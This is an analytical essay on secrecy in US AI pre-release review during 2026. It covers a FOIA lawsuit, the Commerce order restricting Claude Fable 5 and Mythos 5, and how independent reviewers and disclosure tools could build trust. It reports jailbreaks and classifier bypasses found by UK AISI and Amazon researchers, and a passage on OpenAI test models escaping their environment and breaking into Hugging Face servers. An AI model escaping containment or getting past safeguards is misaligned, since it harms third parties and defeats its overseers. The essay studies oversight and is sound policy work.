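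The official's remark only asserts a right not to publish. A better reason is that the document was still changing, and The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. But agencies often publish draft rules to get comments, and this document was finished enough for companies to agree to it. TechRadar's point about classified tests applies to the benchmark but not to the rest. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

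A Semafor columnist partly defended the secrecy. He argued that critics should not worry that the government is hiding something important, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". In his view, nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and companies know far more about AI safety than officials do. He said the government gains early knowledge of what is coming, which could be strategically valuable for hacking and for defending against it, and which governments keep private anyway. He conceded that the secrecy does not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

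The head start is a real benefit, but it comes from early access to the models and from keeping the findings private, so the government would still have it if everyone could read the terms of access. The claim that there is little to hide also weakens the security argument, because publishing a document with little in it can't be very dangerous, though it may embarrass the government if it has announced a review without deciding how to carry one out.

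Critics with opposing aims for AI policy disliked the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a civilian agency to oversee the models in public view.

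Nolan also reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Without seeing the terms, these developers can't respond or find out how to submit their own models, so the secrecy puts them at a commercial disadvantage, whatever the government intended.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for records about the framework and about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE on 14 July without naming any participating company or giving the terms of joining. Protect Democracy filed its requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone obtain federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

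GOLD EAGLE has both kinds of secret. The flaws it collects, like those Mythos found, are dangerous to reveal until they are fixed, but there is no such danger in revealing the terms on which companies join.

By the end of August no agency had produced a record. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, had replied only that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the group is not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and the threshold. The group is asking for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' identities and the criteria for granting access. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered.

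The complaint contrasts the government's silence with companies' recent disclosures. In July, models under test at OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents involved. Protect Democracy argues that independent evaluators trying to prevent a repeat cannot know whether the government's review even tests for this kind of failure.

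The comparison is strong because these were findings about a real attack, and researchers still published a great deal. It is also somewhat unfair, because OpenAI had already been embarrassed and had reasons to reassure people, while the government was describing a process that had barely started.

Protect Democracy sometimes overstates its case. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes on its behalf that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, but the framework is voluntary on its face and the June order disclaims any licensing power. Companies still had reason to doubt how voluntary it was, since the Commerce Department had already used export controls against Claude Fable 5. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot check whether a company that declines to take part faces any consequence.

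### What the 30 October letter withheld

In a status report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. On 30 October the government refused to release anything.

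Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the attached index, in which the government had to describe each withheld record without revealing its contents. Officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages.

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
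| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers information classified for national security. Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president. The government cited national security for 29 of the 30 records and commercial confidentiality for 28.

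The claim about the framework is the most surprising, because in August the White House official had called it unclassified while defending the decision to withhold it. In October the government withheld it under an exemption for classified information, and wrote that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have spoken loosely, the text may quote the classified threshold, or somebody may have classified it later. If the threshold was the only problem, officials could have blacked it out, since the Act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, but they claimed that they could separate nothing.

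That is hard to reconcile with officials having gone through the document with company staff, since only people with clearance may receive classified information. Those employees may all have had clearance, or may have seen a version with parts removed, but the government has not said which. The press had also been reporting the exclusion of open models since August, without any obvious damage. A leak doesn't oblige the government to confirm a document, but its effects are some evidence of how dangerous the contents are.

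The government's other grounds for withholding the framework also have problems. The 2015 Act protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, so it is an odd fit for a rulebook the government wrote itself. Exemption 5 usually protects discussions before a decision, and officials had described the framework as complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege". The government might answer that the text reflects communications with the president. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of 6 November.

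The withheld draft order is a more ordinary case, because governments often keep drafts and legal advice confidential. But it was the only record that officials cited as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The published order refers only to the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, without naming a statute. Officials may need little authority to run a truly voluntary programme, and publishing that argument would not harm security.

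Officials said they withheld the trusted partners' names because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. A company has a fair interest in protecting its customer list, and thieves might target organisations known to have early access to a powerful hacking model. However, Anthropic had publicly named leading members of Project Glasswing when it gave them Mythos in April.

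The names also matter apart from security, because early access is valuable. In its complaint, Protect Democracy raises the possibility that officials grant it through favouritism or undue influence. The government could have released its selection criteria without naming anyone, but none of the 30 descriptions mentions them. None mentions terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, one of the four categories requested, either. Either no such records exist or the search missed them.

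According to the index, the first message naming trusted partners was sent on 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore deciding who could use unreleased models before they had finished writing the rules for those decisions.

### The testing centre in November

CAISI (CAISSI since the autumn) was still not publishing its research in November. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew of the conversations and spoke anonymously. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre had stopped publishing reports. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

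The centre also had a budget of just $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. The White House had removed one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Lack of staff and money could explain fewer reports, but not a complete stop that began with an instruction.

Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A tester with the president's attention might do more to stop a dangerous release than one whose published reports officials ignore. Transformer's account suggests that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on events in June.

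Publication had let outsiders check for interference by comparing CAISI's results with those of UK AISI or the developers and asking about any differences. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that officials were treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, when decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". If the White House softened a finding before anyone else saw it, only CAISI's staff would be able to tell.

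## What happened when the government restricted a model without publishing its evidence?

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

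Officials did not publish the evidence behind the order or explain in any detail why they lifted it. Most of the public record comes from Anthropic, which was losing business, and from officials who were angry with the company.

### What people could read on launch day

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations and pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5, which has no such barrier to hacking requests. Anthropic wrote that models this capable "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", so by its own account Fable 5 was safe to sell only if the safeguards worked.

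The announcement also admitted that, in a short test, UK AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. Outside testers had not found one. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, wrote on X the same day that his team needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

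Davies had told the public how long the attack took and how far it got, without revealing the method. In his quoted posts, he does not compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic reported that an unnamed partner found Fable 5's safeguards against hacking the most robust of any model it tested, even against 30 publicly known bypass techniques. Both findings can be true because the British team developed its own technique.

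### The letter of 12 June

Amazon's researchers found another way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards against hacking. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that the researchers had obtained "information that could be used in cyberattacks". Amazon had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic (Jacobs, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*), so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm.

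David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic's public statement of 12 June does not mention this request.

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving either of two AI models to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, and his department declined to comment. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw.

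He did name his legal powers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two, one covering emerging technologies essential to national security and the other covering goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the government had never used these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

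Anthropic knew more than the public about the government's evidence but still had to guess what the order was based on. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

Officials' comments over the next few days were mostly about Anthropic's behaviour. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that others told Axios Anthropic should have waited for the review process in the president's June order, although that process was voluntary and did not yet exist. If Anthropic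 had refused to fix a serious flaw, that would be a good reason to act, but nobody could judge how serious the flaw was from complaints about the company's attitude.

Because the government released so little information, journalists confused the two bypasses. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had dismissed the British finding as minor, but the company was responding to the Amazon report.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting of a third explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no hacking classifiers to bypass, when the reported flaw was in Fable 5's classifiers. It would also explain why the order covered only foreigners, even though a dangerous bypass would be dangerous in American hands too. But the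 account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says that nobody raised the issue with it. Officials may instead have used export law because it was the quickest tool available, and restricted both models because they share the same underlying model.

### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic argued on 12 June that the bypass gave no help beyond what was already available, because the flaws Fable 5 had found were few, minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which the company had not mentioned on 12 June. Anthropic said that every model it tested could write the same demonstration,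 and it named eight, including its own small model Haiku 4.5.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter to Lutnick. Few of them had seen the evidence. One signatory, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her as saying its contents "should never have triggered an export control". The other signatories presumably relied on Anthropic's account and their own experience with these models.

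Moussouris also said that the researchers had tested the models on code whose flaws were already public or had been planted. Mayer Brown's lawyers, citing press reports, describe the concern as a bypass that could unlock Fable 5's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws. Both accounts may be right, since the first describes what the researchers tested and the second describes what officials feared the bypass could make possible.

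Anthropic's comparison mainly addresses the demonstration that the researchers tested. If small models can also write it, it gave attackers almost nothing new. But a task that every model can do is too easy to show whether the bypass reached the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. A better test would apply the bypass to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 then succeeded, the bypass would have real marginal uplift. Anthropic said that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it published no results from such a test.

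*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that Anthropic cannot call a model uniquely dangerous and also say that a bypass of its safeguards gives no meaningful uplift. The two claims are compatible if the bypass defeated only a small part of the safeguards, as Anthropic says it did. According to the company, it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the bypass let through only requests of that kind. To check this, an outsider would need to know how far the bypass could go, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published that.

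The government does not seem to have publicly answered Anthropic's claim that an attacker could get the same help from other models. Sacks said that there was a bypass and that Anthropic should fix it, which does not address that claim. The order also left Opus 4.8 on sale. If officials believed the claim and thought the help described in Amazon's report was dangerous in itself, they had as much reason to restrict Opus 4.8. So they either doubted the claim or were worried about something beyond the reported results.

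The public evidence supported, at most, the claim that the government could not rule out marginal uplift. That might justify a short pause while testers tried harder tasks. But the same reasoning would apply to almost any capable model with a newly discovered bypass, and Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases.

### What changed before the order ended

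The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it without a licence, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. In the passages Reddie quotes, Lutnick did not say which safeguards he meant or whether they were new. This needed explaining because Mythos 5 had gone only to selected organisations from the start. The letter did not lift the restriction on Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards but much wider public access.

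For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. If one attempt in 100 got through, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors for people who keep trying. The company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

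Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the fix, a classifier, catches one known kind of request but doesn't remove the model's ability or stop techniques that nobody has found yet. If officials feared that other bypasses would open up the model's full abilities, the fix gave them little reassurance. If they feared only the technique in the report, the fix dealt with it, but they should then have answered the claim that weaker models could do the same.

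CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards before the government lifted the order. The public learned its verdict from Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI itself was under instructions not to publish, so the company under review was reporting its own examiner's conclusion. The wording leaves it unclear whether "they" means only the new safeguards or the old ones as well. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the protection that another part of the Commerce Department had found inadequate. (Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so this would not prove that the order was a mistake.)

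Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, share its threat reports before publishing them, set up teams to work on shared government priorities, and supply computing power for official testing. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports. He did not mention any evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier, CAISI's tests or the promises led the department to lift the controls.

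### What officials could have published on 12 June

An official with an urgent warning may have to act before writing a full explanation. Even thezvi, a fierce critic of the order, says the White House should get some deference when it claims an emergency. But most of the evidence would have been safe to publish with the order or within a few days.

| Evidence | Risk of publishing it on 12 June | What the public got |
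|---|---|---|
| The letter and its legal grounds | None | Press accounts of a leaked copy |
| The kind of problem: a bypass of the hacking safeguards | Very little, since UK AISI had announced one on 9 June | The company's account, the same day |
| How many flaws the model found, and whether they were already public | Very little if they were known or planted | General descriptions, without a number |
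| Whether other models could do the same | Very little | The company's claim on 12 June and its list of models on 30 June |
| How far the bypass worked beyond the reported cases | Some, if it worked widely | The company's assurance |
| What Anthropic had to do to end the order | None | Sacks's general demand for a fix |
| The prompts and the exploit code | Some, if the method worked on other models | An outside expert's description of the method |

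The prompts were the riskiest item, but they were less dangerous than usual because nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 while the model was switched off. Moussouris also described the method publicly in June, before the model returned. The government could still have withheld the prompts, because the public did not need them to ask whether other models could do the same.

Publishing the comparison early would have helped most. Experts outside the government could have tried the same tasks on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that weekend, because both were still available. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers had run their requests on Mythos and Opus as well as Fable 5, so officials may already have had part of the comparison. If the results had supported the order, the government could have answered its critics much better with them than with complaints about recklessness.

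The government may have had proper reasons for silence. The report belonged to Amazon, which may not have wanted it published. And if the story about a China-linked group was true, a detailed explanation could have revealed to that group what American intelligence knew. But neither reason would have prevented Lutnick from publishing his own letter or saying whether his staff had tested other models.

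Withholding the evidence also made it harder to rule out a bad motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Mishcon de Reya reports that a federal judge found the government's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish the company. This history gave officials a particular reason to show their evidence for the June order. It doesn't show that the order was a punishment, since a government can dislike a company and still be right about its product.

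The order lasted 18 days. In that time, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of his country's hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, and the open letter warned that people defending computer systems had lost some of their best tools. On the day Fable 5 returned, Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, still described the controls as ones that the department "never explained".

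## Can trusted reviewers stand in for the public?

CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but the public heard its verdict only from Anthropic. A trusted reviewer has to be able to report its own findings, and the public needs reasons to believe them.

Outside checks on AI tests are rare even when nothing is secret. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings can produce such gaps without anyone making a mistake. But if honest testers often get different results on a public test, readers have reason to be wary of a single party's result on a hidden one.

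### What an endorsement has to rest on

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory asks a biosecurity professor to check its claim that the new model beat the older one by 37 percentage points. She reads the material and announces the claim is sound.

The reviewer's announcement is worth little unless she saw everything the claim depends on, including the name of the hard step, the volunteers' records and the transcripts. If the laboratory showed her only a summary, she knows roughly what the public knows.

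The laboratory also has to ask the reviewer the right question. If it asks only whether the statistics are correct, her answer doesn't cover whether the harmless bacterium is a fair substitute for the pathogen.

A reviewer's independence depends on who picked her as well as who pays her. A laboratory can choose an unpaid professor who already shares its views. It could also approach five professors and name only the one who agreed with it, so each reviewer has to be free to publish a dissent. An endorsement should persuade a careful reader only to the extent that the reviewer would probably have objected to a false claim.

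### Governments that test before release

Government testing starts with an agreement between an institute and a developer. The developer hands over a model before release, often with weakened safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The institute runs its own tests and reports its findings to the developer, and someone then decides which findings to make public.

CAISI had agreements with five developers by May 2026. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and the agreements it signed that month allow testing in classified environments. Government scientists can therefore test models using secret knowledge that a company's own testers lack, as the nuclear agency does with Claude.

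CAISI would be a good reviewer of a company's claims, since it has no model to sell, but it is a poor reviewer of the government's own restrictions, because it belongs to the department that imposed the order on Fable 5 and can't publish its assessments. UK AISI answers to a different government and does publish, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it may have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that UK AISI and Apollo, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

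### How much access is enough?

That paper sorts the access that outside evaluators get into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including versions without safety training, read its reasoning and switch its filters on or off | Basic facts about training topics, safeguards and the developer's own test results | At least 20 business days |
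| AL2 | Also train it further, change how it picks words, and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The researchers match these levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without fully defining it. They think the Code requires at least AL1 and that companies could offer AL2 today. In practice, evaluators get less time than even AL1 specifies, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried AL3, which gives full access to a model's internals, on any closed model.

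The levels are mainly designed to catch dangers a developer has missed. Deeper access helps because a model can have abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. Reviewers need different access to check a claim that a model *is* dangerous. If a model gives a beginner working instructions, a reviewer can confirm this by reading the answer, without examining the model's internal workings.

The professor checking the invented laboratory would therefore want AL3's information, especially the full reports and transcripts, but could manage with AL1's access to the model. She would also need time to repeat some of the tests, because rushed evaluators can overestimate a danger as well as miss one. The researchers say companies need not offer the same level on every dimension.

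At the other extreme, a developer can only assure an evaluator that its internal results agree with the evaluator's. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The evaluator learns a little about whether it missed something, but still has to rely on the company's word, as the public does.

### Reading the company's own report

Some reviewers check a developer's written argument instead of testing the model themselves. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, starting with a pilot in 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe.

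Anthropic sent METR (2025) both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so its staff could see what the redactions hid from the public. METR also interviewed key employees and received written answers and internal documents, including a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. This is unusually good access, because an outsider is more likely to find a weak point if the company's internal critics have already looked for one.

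METR followed a similar procedure for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR (2026). In the published review, METR tries to mark which of its conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see, so a sceptic can set those aside and judge the rest.

Anthropic revised the report, so METR reviewed both the February and March versions and listed the differences between its two reviews. METR also promised to review the report again if Anthropic published a version with changes that affected METR's opinions (METR's summary, March 2026). Without that promise, a company could get an endorsement for one draft and publish another.

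METR's review of Anthropic's arguments on automated research, in which METR found the conclusion inadequately supported, also has two versions. METR recommends reading the original because it evaluates the report as Anthropic first sent it. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR staff drew on a version of the report containing five passages that the public version omits.

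These reviews cover sabotage and automated research, not biological weapons or hacking, and in each one METR was checking Anthropic's claim that a risk was *low*. No one seems to have done a similar review of a company's claim that its model is too dangerous to release. METR was also judging the company's argument, which is a smaller job than building its own case about the model's risks.

### What Anthropic has promised reviewers

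Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to part of this practice. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In a full external review, at least one reviewer sees each section, with cuts only where the law requires them or to protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

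Reviewers also describe the general nature of the redactions, say whether they accept Anthropic's stated reasons for them, and judge whether the cuts fairly balance the company's interests and the public's. They also say whether any cut is material to their disagreements with the report. This is the most useful part for readers, who can then tell whether the dispute is about something they can read.

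Anthropic has committed to such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", which is much narrower than the description suggests. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or that automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If a model gave beginners excellent help with a biological weapon but did not meet this test, Anthropic could remove most of the biological evidence from its report without having to hold a review.

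A report counts as significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company, decides whether a report meets this test. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object. The trust can also request a review of any report and must approve the reviewers. It gained these powers in April, according to Anthropic's change log.

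Anthropic's board and trust see the report only after the chief executive has approved it, and reviewers get it within a week of them. The review may therefore appear after Anthropic has made its decision, though the company says it will try to move the review earlier. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomed the added transparency but observed that risk reports "still largely rely on self-reporting".

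### Panels that someone picks

A developer can also appoint experts for a particular job. The advisory board for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which included two funders' representatives, is a mild example. Anthropic has hired six security firms to check the software flaws its models find. Governments do something similar by giving experts security clearances, as they did for the Skipjack panel and the bird flu board.

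The table compares these arrangements on the four conditions.

| Reviewer | Access | Question | Pay and appointment | Freedom to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Good, including classified settings | What a model can do | Part of the government, so conflicted over the government's own restrictions | Almost none in public since June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Good, but sometimes brief | What a model can do and whether its safeguards hold | British government; needs the developer's consent | Publishes some findings |
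| METR on Anthropic's reports | Unredacted reports and staff | Whether Anthropic's argument holds, on a few risks | Anthropic invites it | Has published an unfavourable verdict |
| Anthropic's six security firms | Full details of the flaws they receive | Whether each flaw is real, and how serious | Anthropic picks and hires them | The public sees pooled results on Anthropic's website |
| The Skipjack panel | The whole cipher | The cipher alone | The government invited its members | Could publish anything but the design |

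None of the reviewers meets all four conditions, and they fail different ones. A government restriction would be more credible if an institute with CAISI's access tested the model and an organisation with METR's freedom to publish read the results.

### Capture, scope and silence

Critics worry that reviewers who need a company's goodwill to get access will go easy on it. METR's criticism of the February report is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, since it embarrassed Anthropic, which had given METR access. But it is only one case, and the criticism did not stop Anthropic from launching a product. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. It also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies, which is a weak test because a team that earned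 90% of its income from them could pass.

The policy does less to address how reviewers are chosen. Anthropic may in good faith prefer reviewers whose outlook it finds sensible, and their verdicts will then tend to suit it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes measures against gaming the rules, including spot checks and verification by lottery. If a lottery chose the reviewer from a list of qualified organisations, a company could not pick a sympathetic one. Governments need a similar rule, because an official who restricts a model should not also choose who checks the reasons for the restriction.

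Another objection is that officials can quote a narrow finding as though it were a broad one, as they could with the Skipjack panel's verdict on the cipher. METR guards against this by naming the section it reviewed. Dividing a review among experts can also leave a less obvious gap. Anthropic's policy allows it to send different sections to different experts, which makes sense because few people understand both virology and software security. But a virologist might confirm that a model's help is dangerous, and a security expert might confirm that its filters stop 99% of attempts, without anyone asking whether the remaining 1% is enough for an attacker.

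A critic who accepts clearance can no longer speak freely about what they learn, even to correct an official who misstates it. Ray Kidder made some of his best points about the hydrogen bomb article in letters that stayed secret for about two decades. A panel may also lose the toughest critics if they refuse clearance to avoid being silenced.

Reviewers with security clearance can still be allowed to dissent publicly. The bird flu board's members received a classified briefing, and the board still published its split vote and the minority's reasons. If the reasons are too sensitive to print, a government could let each cleared reviewer publish only the word "agree" or "disagree", which gives an attacker nothing useful and stops officials from presenting a divided panel as united. It also helps to leave some good critics uncleared so that they can argue freely about the public evidence. Most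 company test results require only a confidentiality agreement, not clearance, and the company can choose generous terms.

### Deciding who sees which page

Reviewers have less to vouch for when whoever restricts a model publishes everything that is safe to publish. *Epistemic Norms* offers a four-level "disclosure ladder". L0 material is public, L1 is public with the dangerous parts redacted, L2 is available only to vetted outsiders under agreed terms, and L3 is locked until the risk falls. Anyone who places material at L3 immediately announces that it exists and why it is locked.

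A single study can use every level. The invented laboratory could put its group sizes and success counts at L0, a task description that leaves out the name of the step at L1, and the transcripts at L2. L3 suits software flaws best, while L2 matters more for biology because the danger there may never pass.

Keivan Navaie's paper makes a comparison with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not the recipe for making the drug. The comparison is helpful but a little too reassuring, because a drug's recipe is separate from the evidence that the drug works, while a model's dangerous answers are often the evidence that it is dangerous.

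Navaie also proposes that a committee of at least three people decide on each restriction: the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert in the subject. Anyone could challenge a restriction, and at least half the members of the committee reviewing the challenge would have to be new. If the knowledge were proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but claims about reducing catastrophic risk would still require a named outsider to take part. Including the lead researcher is a weakness, because that person may have the strongest motive to hide a flaw in the study.

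The proposal remains untested. In his own early check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. This suggests that outside review is far from routine, but he coded the papers himself, and with so few of them the true share citing such a test could be as high as about 28%.

### Proving that a hidden document existed

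Readers may also doubt that a document withheld today will be unchanged when it is released. A cryptographic commitment published now reveals nothing about the document but lets them check later that it hasn't changed.

It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code or to construct a second file with the same code.

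Suppose the invented laboratory finishes its secret report, *D*, on 1 March. It generates a long random string, *r*, and publishes only the hash of the two together, *c* = *H*(*r*, *D*), where *H* is the hash function. In October, when the danger has passed, it publishes *D* and *r*. Anyone can then recompute the hash. If the result equals *c*, the laboratory had the report by the day *c* appeared and has not changed it since.

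The random string prevents an attacker from guessing the hidden document. Without it, if the document were a short sentence naming one of 1,000 possible laboratory steps, the attacker could hash all 1,000 versions almost instantly and see which matched. With a random string of 256 bits, the attacker would also have to guess one of 2<sup>256</sup> strings, which is infeasible.

The hash does not show whether the report is true. A laboratory can commit to a badly designed study or an invented one. It can also commit to two reports, one concluding that the model is dangerous and one that it is safe, and later open whichever suits it. A numbered public list of every commitment would partly solve this, because people could see which ones were never opened.

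Commitments can help even if the document never becomes public. A reviewer who reads it in a secure room can recompute its hash and confirm that it is the file the minister saw. The Commerce Department could have published a hash of its evidence with the letter of 12 June without revealing anything about the bypass. A judge or a congressional committee could then have checked that the evidence predated the order.

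### The Mythos hashes

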